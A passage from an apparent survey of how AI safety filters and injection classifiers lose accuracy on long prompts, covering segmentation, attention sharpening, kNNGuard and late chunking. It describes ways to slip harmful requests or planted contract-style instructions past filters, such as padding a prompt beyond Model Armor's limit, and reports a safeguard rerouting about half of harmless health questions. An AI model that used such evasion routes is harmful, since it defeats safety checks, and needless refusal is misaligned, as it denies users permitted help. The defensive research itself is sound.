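Splitting the text raised recall more than the other remedies did. Chen and colleagues divided each text into non-overlapping segments of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, ran the guardrail on each segment, and flagged the text if any segment was unsafe (the maximum rule). The table shows means over six guardrails.

| Segment length | F1, 256-word texts | F1, 32,768-word texts | False-positive rate, 256-word texts | False-positive rate, 32,768-word texts |
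|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut | 82.7 | 40.2 | – | – |
| 512 words | 81.7 | 77.5 | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| 256 words | 81.7 | 78.1 | 14.2% | 45.4% |
| 128 words | 81.9 | 77.4 | 17.8% | 57.7% |
| 64 words | 81.5 | 76.1 | 21.8% | 75.5% |

Splitting texts into segments nearly doubled F1 on the longest texts, and the score hardly changed with segment length. But the false-positive rate more than doubled as segments shrank from 512 words to 64. F1 barely reflects this because 58% of the texts in the set are unsafe, which leaves relatively few safe texts to flag wrongly. For a filter with mostly harmless users, 512-word segments would be the best of the four lengths by a wide margin.

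These false-positive rates are hard to apply to real prompts because two features of the test bias them in opposite directions. Some of the safe passages come from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms, which raises the rate even for single-segment texts. The filler, however, had already passed guardrail screening. Going from one 512-word segment to 64 adds 21 percentage points of false alarms, which an error rate of only about 0.4% per added segment would produce if errors were independent. Ordinary, unscreened text would probably cause more false alarms.

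Chen and colleagues also let the segment length depend on the text. For each guardrail and each combination of text length and type (prompt or response), they used 70% of the passages to find the setting with the best F1, including the option of leaving the text uncut. In use, the guardrail first classifies the whole text. If it classifies the text as unsafe, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the software applies the chosen setting. The next table gives F1 on the other 30% of the passages and the results of a second remedy, attention sharpening.

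| Guardrail | Uncut | Segments | Attention sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V2 | 48.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 63.5 |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 53.8 | 82.8 | 75.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 84.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 80.3 | 85.2 | 83.3 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Mean | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |

The guardrails that performed worst on long texts gained about 30 points, while PolyGuard, which was already robust, gained 2. Choosing settings by length made little difference, since the best single setting for all texts reached a mean of 80.4.

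The mean false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. Recall, estimated from the averages, rose from about 53% to about 84%. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were unsafe, the guardrails would catch about 84 of them instead of 53, and would block about 2,900 harmless prompts instead of 1,700. Neither version would be usable as a filter without a stricter threshold, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain in recall would remain at that threshold.

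Classifying by segments also takes more computation. The guardrails processed 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single reading for 256-word texts, and 2.9 times as many for 32,768-word texts. If a text passes the first reading, the guardrail reads it again in pieces, and each piece needs its own copy of the guardrail's instructions.

Chen and colleagues then applied the same settings to four other collections. On two sets of long prompts written to get past safety measures, mean recall rose from 74% to 100% and from 65% to 81%. These sets contain no safe texts, so a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 100% recall. On two sets of long model responses, F1 rose from 52 to 78 and from 54 to 76. The response sets also use Wikipedia filler around a labelled passage, so they are not independent evidence about naturally long texts.

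### Sharpening attention

Attention sharpening changes how the guardrail weights tokens instead of cutting the text. An attention head turns the tokens' relevance scores into weights by the same formula as attention pooling. Sharpening first divides the scores by a number τ below 1. If one unsafe token has a score of 2 and fifty filler tokens have a score of 0, the unsafe token gets 13% of the weight without sharpening and 52% with τ = 0.5. Chen and colleagues sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured the unsafe passage over the filler, and again chose the settings by text length and type.

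Sharpening raised mean F1 by about two thirds as much as cutting did. It used 1.5 to 1.8 times the tokens of a single reading, and the false-positive rate rose only to 21.9%. Sharpening requires modifying the model's internal computation, so operators cannot use it on guardrails available only as an online service. In principle, an operator could sharpen an encoder's attention too, but these tests covered only guardrail language models.

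### Passages that resemble their surroundings

A harmful request in the middle of an encyclopedia article is out of place, which might make it easier or harder to find than a hostile line in a travel plan. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, avoided this mismatch by taking harmful and harmless sentences from the same collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments. They mixed the sentences at random, numbered them, and asked three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to list the harmful ones.

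Recall fell as harmless sentences were added around a fixed number of harmful ones, so dilution does not depend on a clash of styles. Precision, the proportion of listed sentences that were harmful, also fell. That would happen even if the models judged each sentence as well as before, because more harmless sentences give more chances for a false alarm. In 1,500-token prompts, the models were best at finding harmful sentences in the first third and worst in the last, and they found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse.

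The models often listed about the right number of harmful sentences but picked the wrong ones. They seem to have roughly estimated how much harm a prompt contained but failed to locate it.

Judging sentences one at a time had the opposite weakness. Llama 3 caught 98% of toxic comments this way, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. In mixed prompts, its recall was lower, and its precision was sometimes higher in the shorter ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that their prompts lack natural coherence, which may make the task easier because the models don't have to follow a narrative.

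### Planted passages and small encoders

None of the guardrails that Chen and colleagues tested produces a sentence embedding, but like an embedding classifier, each bases its verdict on a single vector, in this case the one at the last token. The guardrails were trained to put safety-relevant information into that vector. A general-purpose encoder is not trained to do this, and if it uses mean pooling, its last step gives every token the same weight. It is therefore reasonable to expect an embedding classifier to lose at least as much to dilution. The loss in the repeated texts may not carry over, though, because repeating a passage leaves a plain average unchanged.

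The direct evidence on embeddings comes from research on search. In *Long-Context Embedding Models are Blind Beyond 4K Tokens*, Ognawala and C-G (2025) tested jina-v3, an encoder from their own company, Jina AI. They planted one sentence in snippets from old books and measured the similarity between the text and a question that the sentence answers indirectly. For the question of who has been to Dresden, for example, they planted a sentence about someone who lives next to the city's opera house.

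The AUROC for telling texts with the sentence from texts without it was 0.81 at 128 tokens, 0.66 at about 1,000 and 0.50, or chance, at about 8,000. Performance also fell quickly with length when the sentence named Dresden outright. The AUROC values are rough because the design implies only 22 texts without the sentence at each length. They are also based on cosine similarity, not the scores of a trained classifier.

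*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven small encoder classifiers that detect prompt injection, which is closer to the task of a safety filter. The test texts were legal contracts with planted instructions meant to influence an AI reviewer. Some instructions were written like common prompt attacks and others like contract clauses. For most classifiers, the software cut each contract into 512-token windows without overlap and flagged the contract if any window scored above 0.5.

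Heimann and colleagues scored each instruction alone and inside 60 contracts. The planted columns below cover only instructions that the classifier flagged on their own and contracts that it did not flag before an instruction was planted in them.

| Classifier | Attack-style, flagged alone | Same instructions, planted | Clause-style, flagged alone | Same instructions, planted | Harmless insertions flagged |
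|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2 of 4 | 90% | 0 of 5 | – | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (86M) | 3 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 5 | 3% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% | 1 of 5 | 5% | 3% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% | 0 of 5 | – | 0% |
| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% | 2 of 5 | 54% | 38% |

The contracts were already split into segments here, so the planted instructions were weakened within a single window. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of the four attack-style instructions on their own but missed them 98% of the time with at most 512 tokens around them. A window of that length can therefore be too long for detecting a short passage. Most classifiers missed the clause-style instructions even in isolation, so shorter windows would not help with those.

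Horizon Labs' classifier, which reads 2,048 tokens at a time, held up best, and its developers had trained it on instructions hidden in documents. But it also flagged 38% of the contracts after a harmless insertion, so it partly reacts to any edit that looks out of place. To learn the difference, a classifier needs training texts with harmless insertions as well as unsafe ones, placed in varied positions. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a sentence classifier trained on texts with a malicious sentence inserted at a random sentence boundary, so that the classifier cannot rely on the sentence's position.

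Shorter windows may cause false positives. Heimann and colleagues also scored harmless pieces of contracts, from 2 tokens up to several hundred. Prompt Guard 1 flagged at least 37% of the 64-token pieces, and its rate was 37 points lower at 96 tokens. Two other classifiers flagged almost every piece longer than about 24 tokens and more than 90% of clean full contracts. Most of the eleven classifiers flagged almost no pieces at any length, so an operator would have to run this check on their own classifier before cutting prompts into sentences.

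## Tests on prompts that are long to begin with

Planted passages let researchers control exactly how much of a text is unsafe, but users rarely surround a harmful request with Wikipedia articles. Researchers can instead compare a filter's results on short prompts and on prompts that were already long when collected, with one label for each whole prompt. But they usually don't know which part of an unsafe prompt led to its label, or how large that part is.

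Ronchetti (2026) ran a test of this type in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. kNNGuard, a guardrail that Mahmoud Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced earlier that year, needs stored examples but no training. Half of it is a nearest-neighbour classifier on sentence embeddings.

### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

The operator supplies 50 examples of prompts to allow and 50 to reject. Two branches then score each new prompt.

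The embedding branch turns the prompt into a vector with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which discards everything after 256 tokens. It finds the 13 stored examples at the smallest cosine distance and lets them vote, with more weight for closer ones:

score = (w₁y₁ + … + w₁₃y₁₃) / (w₁ + … + w₁₃), where wᵢ = 1/dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance to example i, and yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. With only three neighbours, at distances of 0.2 (reject), 0.4 (allow) and 0.5 (reject), the weights are 5, 2.5 and 2, so the score is 7/9.5, or 0.74.

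The hidden-state branch gives the prompt to a language model with an instruction to judge it. It takes the model's hidden state, its internal vector, at the last token from nine layers spread evenly through the network. In each layer, it standardizes every coordinate with the stored examples' mean and standard deviation, then applies the same vote. The branch's score is an average over the layers, with more weight on those that separate the allowed examples from the rejected ones more clearly.

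To combine the two branches, kNNGuard measures each branch's confidence by how far its score is from 0.5. If one branch's confidence is more than 0.1 higher than the other's, kNNGuard uses that branch's score. Otherwise it combines the two scores in proportion to their confidence.

Ronchetti ran the filter with two language models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it. One task was to detect harmful content in Aegis-2.0, the successor to the Nvidia dataset that Zheng and colleagues used. The other was to detect unsupported answers in HaluBench, where each input consists of a passage, a question and an answer that the passage may or may not support. Each length group had about 250 to 300 inputs, and the longest input overall had 6,459 tokens. The stored examples all had at most 256 tokens. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the two models.

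| Task | Scores used | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | hidden states | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Harmful content | both branches | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| Unsupported answers | hidden states | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| Unsupported answers | both branches | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On inputs of over 1,000 tokens, the hidden-state branch was only slightly better than chance at both tasks. For harmful content, the embedding branch kept the combined filter's score from falling as far. But the embedding branch alone scored 0.785 on the long prompts, higher than the 0.721 of the two branches together. The combination rule lowered the score, presumably because the hidden-state branch was often confident and wrong.

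### Three causes

Ronchetti traces the decline to three causes, one of which is a mismatch in length between the stored examples and the prompt. A language model's last-token vector shifts as the text grows, because attention draws on more tokens. Since kNNGuard adjusts every vector by the average and spread of short examples, a long prompt ends up far from all of them, and its nearest neighbours are weak evidence of its class.

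On HaluBench, Ronchetti compared the average vector of the stored correct answers with that of new correct answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, the cosine similarity was 0.84 for short inputs, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones. Some of this drop could reflect a change in subject or style rather than length, because the stored examples came from only one of HaluBench's six sources.

Truncation is another cause. HaluBench inputs put the passage first and the question and answer last. MiniLM's input limit cut off the question and answer in all the long inputs and more than 60% of the medium ones, so the embedding branch scored those inputs without the answers it was supposed to check.

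The last is dilution, because each branch reduces even a prompt of several thousand tokens to one vector per layer or per text.

Ronchetti tried several changes that need no training:

- **Longer examples.** A second set of 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, each over 512 tokens, takes over whenever a prompt exceeds 256 tokens. As an alternative, Ronchetti tested one mixed set with short and long examples in equal numbers.
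- **An encoder with a longer limit.** Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B replaces MiniLM. It reads up to 32,768 tokens and produces 1,024 numbers instead of 384.
- **Windows.** The embedding branch scores 256-token windows that overlap by 64 tokens. The hidden-state branch scores the vector at every 256th token. Each branch then averages its two highest window scores.

The hidden-state branch can use windows without running the language model again, because the model already computes a vector for every token. But these vectors do not represent separate segments, because the model processes text from left to right. Its vector at token 512, for example, reflects all of the first 512 tokens.

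The next table shows AUROC for detecting harmful content in prompts longer than 1,000 tokens. The last two rows include the separate set of long examples.

| Version | Hidden states | Embeddings | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short examples only | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One mixed set of examples | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate long examples | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| Same, Qwen3 encoder reads the whole prompt | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
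| Same, with windows in both branches | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

### Why 256 tokens did better than the whole prompt

Better examples improved the hidden-state branch, and adding windows improved it further. The 95% confidence intervals before and after adding windows do not overlap (0.673 to 0.765 and 0.790 to 0.861). Averaging the two highest scores worked slightly better than using only the highest, which gave 0.815.

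The embedding branch scored highest, at 0.894, with MiniLM, which encoded only the first 256 tokens of each prompt. With the Qwen3 encoder, it scored 0.847 on whole prompts and 0.853 with windows. That 0.006 difference is too small to matter on a few hundred prompts, so windows did essentially nothing for the sentence embeddings. The combined filter did not beat the embedding branch alone in any of the five versions.

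This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading more text, because the encoder changed at the same time. Ronchetti did not test MiniLM with windows or the Qwen3 encoder on the first 256 tokens alone. On short prompts, the Qwen3 encoder raised the combined score with Gemma from 0.746 to 0.790, so it isn't simply worse. The stored examples may also have made the windows less effective. Ronchetti doesn't mention splitting these examples, and if they stayed whole, the filter compared 256-token windows with texts at least twice as long.

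To explain MiniLM's good result, Ronchetti compares embeddings of 256-token chunks from the start, middle and end of the long prompts. Their AUROCs were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.81 on the prompts used with Qwen3.5-4B, and 0.85, 0.88 and 0.85 on those used with Gemma. Harmful content evidently ran through most of the unsafe prompts, so the opening was usually enough to recognise them.

These figures also limit how many of the unsafe prompts could have been mixed. Suppose that in a share m of them the last chunk is harmless and looks just like a chunk from a safe prompt. Those prompts contribute an AUROC of 0.5, and the others contribute at most 1, so the AUROC for last chunks can't exceed

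(1 − m) × 1 + m × 0.5 = 1 − m/2

An AUROC of 0.81 therefore means that m is at most 38%. If the encoder reaches an AUROC of only 0.9 on harmful chunks, m is about 22%. So a minority of the prompts could still have ended harmlessly, but the score depends mainly on prompts that are harmful from beginning to end. If each unsafe prompt had instead contained one harmful chunk placed at random among ten, the AUROC for any fixed position would have been around 0.54.

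The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter handles a long itinerary with one hostile line. A filter that reads only the first 256 tokens can't catch a line on page five, but it could still do well on these data. Likewise, if most unsafe prompts were harmful throughout, the gain from windows in the hidden-state branch can't come mainly from finding isolated passages. It may come from using hidden states at several points in a long text instead of one vector at the end.

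The choice of examples affected the embedding branch more than anything else. Replacing short examples with long ones raised its AUROC from 0.785 to 0.894, even though MiniLM read no more than 256 tokens of any prompt. This may be because many short examples were only a sentence or two, or because people write long prompts in a different style from the first line on. Either way, an operator can easily use long examples. The mixed set did as well as the long examples on long prompts but lowered the combined score on short ones, from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma. The separate sets did not affect results on short prompts.

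Ronchetti reports AUROC separately for each length group and gives no recall or false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Longer prompts have more windows and therefore more chances of a high score, so one threshold for all lengths might perform much worse than these AUROCs suggest.

### Checking an answer against a passage

On HaluBench, windows did not help either branch. Ronchetti cut only the passage and attached the question and answer to every window, so each vector reflected both the answer and a piece of the evidence. The embedding branch still stayed close to chance, between about 0.46 and 0.56, in every version and at every length, including short inputs that MiniLM could read in full. An answer with the wrong date has almost the same embedding as one with the right date, so the nearest stored examples don't help tell them apart.

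The hidden-state branch could do the task when the passage was short. For inputs of over 1,000 tokens, long examples raised its AUROC from 0.556 to 0.607, and windows lowered it to 0.562. The answer comes at the end, so the model produces the vectors at tokens 256, 512 and so on before it reaches the answer.

Performance was easier to recover on medium inputs, where the mixed set of examples raised the hidden-state AUROC from 0.710 to 0.853, but the separate long set lowered it to 0.649. Ronchetti attributes this to the length of these inputs, 257 to 512 tokens, which falls between the short and long sets. The sources may also have contributed, because the short examples came from one HaluBench source, the long examples came from two others, and only the mixed set covered all three.

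### Long documents whose opening is enough

Researchers have often found that the opening of a long document provides much of the information needed to classify it. *Text Guide* (Fiok, Karwowski and colleagues, 2021) lists the options for texts that exceed a model's length limit. A developer can keep the beginning, the end or some of both; divide the text and combine the results; use a model with a higher limit; or select the most relevant sentences.

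Their own method ranks words by how useful they are to a simple word-counting classifier. It keeps a little of the start and end of a long text and fills the remaining space with fragments around the highest-ranked words. This worked better than plain truncation on long website texts. A safety filter could use the same idea to keep the words around "worthless", although a user could get past it by insulting someone in less typical words.

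Many early comparisons used few long texts. Fiok and colleagues point out that only 15% of the posts in 20 Newsgroups, a popular test collection, exceed 512 tokens. *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification* (2022) makes the same criticism of a film review collection and argues that truncation can remove important information.

Park, Vyas and Shah (2022), in *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, therefore also reported results for documents of over 512 tokens alone. They compared BERT on the first 512 tokens with more elaborate methods:

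- BERT on the first 512 tokens plus up to 512 tokens of randomly chosen sentences
- Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens by limiting which tokens attend to each other
- ToBERT, which encodes 200-token segments and combines their vectors with another transformer layer
- CogLTX, which trains one model to pick out key sentences and another to classify them

The figures for the news articles are accuracy at recognising extreme partisanship. The others are F1 scores for assigning subject labels to EU laws and genres to book summaries. The last column is the time taken to classify a document, relative to truncated BERT.

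| Method | News articles | EU laws | EU laws, sections reversed | Book summaries | Two summaries joined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens | 88.0 | 66.8 | 62.9 | 60.6 | 52.2 | 1 |
| First 512 plus random sentences | 83.5 | 67.0 | 64.3 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 2.0 |
| Longformer | 93.2 | 44.7 | 47.0 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 11.9 |
| ToBERT | 86.5 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 58.2 | 1.7 |
| CogLTX | 91.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 12.5 |

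Longformer's lead on news articles was measured on about 35 long test articles, so a single article can change the score by almost three points. On EU laws, truncated BERT beat all three elaborate methods. The most informative sections of these laws come first. When Park and colleagues moved them to the end, truncated BERT lost only four points and still roughly matched the best of the elaborate methods.

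Pairs of joined book summaries were the closest thing in this study to mixed prompts, and the only collection on which truncation was the worst method. A classifier needed both summaries to assign all the genres, but the second often lay beyond the limit. Longformer scored 6.6 points higher than truncation. Adding random sentences gained 4.6 points over truncation in a sixth of Longformer's running time.

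That shortcut works because almost any few sentences from a book reveal its genre. But a random 512-token passage from a 6,000-token prompt would include a particular 20-token line only about 9% of the time. The joined summaries cover two subjects, but each typically makes up about half of the text, so they don't test whether a classifier can detect a small unsafe part of a prompt.

In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), Sebők, Kovács and colleagues sorted laws, speeches and news reports in five languages into 21 policy topics. All 40,000 test texts had at least 512 tokens, but whether they were cut at 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens made no significant difference to a Longformer model's results. Sebők and colleagues infer that a text's opening usually reveals its topic.

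They also found that a multilingual encoder with a 512-token limit did better on long texts when its training included long texts, even though it read only their opening, as MiniLM did in Ronchetti's test. Its F1 score on long texts was 0.69 after training on short texts, 0.75 after training on long ones and 0.76 after training on both.

Random pieces of a text can also be enough to identify its document type. In *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks*, Cabrera-Diego (2025) sorted documents from legal arbitration into 18 types, such as contracts, treaties and witness statements. The classifier read a random selection of pieces of at most 128 tokens. Its median F1 score was 0.871 with 20 pieces and 0.898 with 62. Thirty runs with different random selections of 62 pieces scored between 0.891 and 0.904. The median document has 62 paragraphs, so the larger selection covered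 much of a typical document. Cabrera-Diego did not compare this method with truncation. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) found that a model could classify about as well from only the highest-ranked sentences as from the full text, with less computation.

Truncation works poorly when the label depends on the whole text, or on a few sentences that could be anywhere in it. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) tested automatic essay grading, and a model given the full essay did better than the same model limited to 512 tokens.

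Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, studied a task closer to finding one harmful passage. From the full text of a scientific paper, a classifier had to rate the damage an invasive species does to its new environment, using six categories. Experts had marked the sentences that supported each rating, about five per paper. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the categories.

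| What the classifier read | F1 |
|---|---|
| Every 512-token segment, with the scores averaged | 0.425 |
| Whole paper in one pass (ModernBERT, up to 8,192 tokens) | 0.433 |
| 15 random sentences | 0.441 |
| 15 sentences picked by a model trained on the experts' choices | 0.523 |

Reading the whole paper was no better than reading 15 random sentences, but choosing the right sentences helped. The test set probably holds only about forty papers, so the first three rows are effectively tied. Brinner and Zarrieß combined the segments by averaging, the rule that gives a few decisive sentences the least influence, and did not try taking the highest score. Their selection model could be a template for a safety filter that scans every sentence with little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. But training such a model requires data in which people have marked the decisive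 sentences, and most safety datasets have only one label per prompt.

### How deployed filters handle long input

Companies that sell or publish guardrails mostly deal with long prompts by setting a maximum length and leaving customers to split anything longer. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request and advises customers to split longer texts. Lakera (2023), a security company, introduced a limit of 8,191 tokens for its filter and told customers to send longer inputs as several parallel requests. Meta gives similar advice for its Llama Prompt Guard 2 models.

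Google has instead raised the limits of Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses for attacks and harmful content. An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for detecting attacks. Detection was less accurate on longer prompts, but the service returned no error, so customers could not tell from the result that a prompt was too long. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* give a limit of 10,000 tokens from July 2025 (2025) and 65,536 from August 2026 (2026).

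The table shows what share of a full-length request the insulting line, at 20 tokens, would make up.

| Filter | Maximum per request | Share of a 20-token line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 characters, about 2,500 tokens | 0.8% |
| Lakera Guard (2023) | 8,191 tokens | 0.2% |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens | 0.03% |

The limits describe how much text each service accepts, not how well it finds a short passage in that text. A service may split the text into smaller pieces internally, but Google does not say in its list of limits whether Model Armor does. An operator who splits a prompt only when it exceeds the maximum may therefore still send pieces in which a short passage is severely diluted.

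Educative's *Understanding OpenAI's Moderation API*, a tutorial for programmers, recommends splitting text into pieces of under 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, for higher accuracy. This repeats advice that OpenAI used to give, but its current *Moderation* guide has no length limit for text and no advice on splitting it. In July 2025, Arthur added splitting to the harmful-request classifier in Shield, the guardrail it sells, according to the release notes (Tatsumi, 2025, *July 16, 2025*). The same update raised the limit of Shield's toxicity classifier from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens.

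Splitting can also be slow if the software sends the pieces one at a time. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* documents how AISIX, a gateway between applications and language models, uses Microsoft's filter. AISIX cuts any text over 10,000 characters into pieces, never truncating it, and checks the pieces in turn, with no cap on their number and no overall deadline. A text of 262,144 characters, the most that Model Armor screens, would take 27 requests, or more than five seconds at 0.2 seconds each.

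Operators also have to decide what to do when a filter has not read all of a text. According to Google Cloud, when a text exceeds Model Armor's limit, the service reports any match it finds and otherwise marks the check as skipped. An application that blocks only reported matches would let a skipped text through, so a user could get a harmful request past the filter by placing it after 65,536 tokens of harmless text. Blocking skipped texts, or splitting them and checking each part, would close this gap.

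## What is lost when segments are judged separately

A filter that checks each segment of a prompt separately processes all of the text but does not evaluate what the segments mean together. It can miss a meaning that no single segment contains, or flag a passage that the rest of the prompt shows to be harmless.

### Meanings that no segment contains

Suppose Section 2 of a shop's contract, on page 1, lets customers return any item within 30 days for a refund. Page 9 says that Section 2 does not apply to items bought in a sale. A consumer group uses a segment classifier to find contracts that deny refunds on sale items. Page 1 promises refunds and page 9 doesn't mention them, so both score low and the classifier misses the contract.

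More training can't fix this under the maximum rule. The classifier has to pass page 1, because many fair contracts contain it, and page 9, because in another contract Section 2 might be about gift wrapping. If both pages score below the threshold, so does the higher score. A rule that accumulates scores, such as noisy-or, could flag the pair, but it would also flag contracts that have two unrelated pages with the same scores as these. Overlapping windows help only if the two statements are close together.

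A segment can lose meaning when its pronouns refer to something named in another segment. In *Late Chunking*, Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024) compared the word "Berlin" with sentences from the city's Wikipedia article. A sentence that begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" had a similarity of 0.71 when the encoder read it alone and 0.82 when the encoder had also read the sentence that names Berlin. A user can also spread harmful intent across a long prompt so that no segment looks unsafe by itself.

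### Passages that the context clears

A sentence can look unsafe when it is read without the rest of the prompt. For example, a forum moderator might paste in a comment that contains a slur and ask whether it breaks the rules. A novelist might ask for help with a chapter in which a kidnapper threatens a family, and a nurse might want a summary of a note about a patient who hears threatening voices.

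Classifiers already flag some harmless text because of its wording, even when they can see the context. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) cites an earlier analysis of toxic-comment classifiers that listed quoted insults as a class of false positives, such as a comment whose writer reports having deleted an insult. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a hospital team found that GPT-4's default content filter blocked prompts because it classified their language as violent, so the team had to install a custom filter configuration.

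*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) measured how a filter treats short medical texts. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard that detects requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passes them to another model. The safeguard rerouted 48.6% of 500 questions from a collection of health searches. It rerouted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" but not "Does a lump mean cancer?" Anthropic describes the safeguard as deliberately cautious and says it affects fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

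Adiniaev and colleagues caution that nobody independently confirmed that the questions were harmless, and that wording and medical content varied together. The questions were also complete prompts, so no context was missing. But sentences cut from a clinical note are similarly short and full of medical terms. If a segment filter flagged each such sentence independently with probability one half, a note with five of them would pass the maximum rule only about 3% of the time.

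*Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* gives more direct evidence. It tested a model on identifying infections caused by a type of catheter. Because of input limits, the model often received only the last two progress notes. It wrongly attributed four infections to the catheter when records elsewhere in the patients' files showed that they already had them on admission. In three other cases, the notes lacked test results that pointed to another source. With the missing information, the model found 90% of the real cases and correctly ruled out 75% of the others, both higher than before. The results are preliminary.

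### Encoding the whole text before cutting it

Late chunking, the method of Günther and colleagues, reverses the usual order of cutting and encoding. The encoder reads the whole text and produces one vector per token, each of which reflects the tokens around it. The software then averages the token vectors separately for each segment:

eₖ = (sum of the token vectors in segment k) / (number of tokens in segment k)

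The method splits texts longer than the encoder's limit into large overlapping pieces and encodes each piece. It needs an encoder that uses mean pooling, but no extra training. *BGE Landmark Embedding* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier trained an encoder to produce vectors for small units of a long text without splitting the text first.

The length-weighted average of the late segment vectors equals the vector that mean pooling would give the whole text. With a linear classifier and no normalisation, the whole prompt's raw score is therefore the same weighted average of its late segments' scores, so the highest segment score is at least as high as the whole prompt's. At the same threshold, late chunking with the maximum rule flags every prompt that the single vector would flag, which isn't guaranteed when segments are encoded separately.

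Günther and colleagues tested three encoders on four search collections. Late chunking raised a 100-point measure of search quality by 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on how they cut the texts. It did not help on two artificial collections in which a short passage sits in a long, unrelated text. They explain that the context is irrelevant there, much as the rest of a travel plan is irrelevant to one insulting line in it.

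In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of late chunking depends on the search task. They compared it with separate encoding on six document collections and on a test of finding a passage within one book. The table shows the average change in search quality over six ways of splitting the text.

| Encoder | Input limit (tokens) | Finding documents | Finding a passage in a book |
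|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v2-small | 8,192 | +6% | −5% |
| jina-v3 | 8,192 | +6% | −30% |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 8,192 | +3% | −53% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 512 | +6% | −4% |

They suggest that late segment vectors encode the broad themes of the document, which makes segments of one book harder to tell apart. They write that every configuration got worse on books, but three of the 24 combinations in their results were level or slightly better. A safety filter's task resembles the book test because the filter has to tell one passage from its neighbours. The losses of up to half are a reason for caution, although they concern similarity search, and a trained classifier might do better.

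A language model can also add context by writing a short explanation of where each segment fits in the document, which is put in front of the segment before encoding. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of search in legal texts with cross-references, Anthropic reported that this reduced failed searches by 35%. Adding keyword search raised the reduction to 49%, and having another model reorder the results raised it to 67%. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) got better results overall with written context than with late chunking, but its written-context system also included keyword search and reordering.

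*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) compares these methods on eight search tasks, most of which need information from outside the segment. On the insurance task, people wrote questions that are ambiguous unless you know the document's structure. On the COVID task, most questions share technical terms with the right segment, so the segment is enough by itself. The scores measure search quality out of 100.

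| Method | Average of eight tasks | Insurance | COVID | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments encoded separately | 52.0 | 12.4 | 61.7 | 17.8 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 15.8 ms |
| Late chunking with extra training | 75.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 15.3 ms |
| Context written by a language model | 72.4 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 1,890.9 ms |
| One vector per token | 59.4 | 16.1 | 78.2 | 15.0 ms |

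Context helped greatly with ambiguous segments but hurt with unambiguous ones. A safety filter encounters both kinds, such as a quoted slur, which needs context, and an insulting line, which doesn't. Late chunking took no longer than separate encoding on these documents, most of which had fewer than 5,000 tokens, but it would need more compute for very long prompts because the encoder has to process them whole.

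The extra training taught the encoder to pick the right segment for a question over segments of other documents and over other segments of the same document. This pushes each segment's vector to reflect the surrounding text while staying distinct from the vectors of its neighbours. When the long training texts were made by joining unrelated segments, the encoder did no better than one that ignores context. The researchers suspect that such texts teach the encoder not to use neighbouring segments. A safety filter trained only on unsafe passages planted in unrelated filler might have the same problem. It would find the passages but might never learn that they can be acceptable in context, such as in a novel or a moderation request.

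### One vector per token

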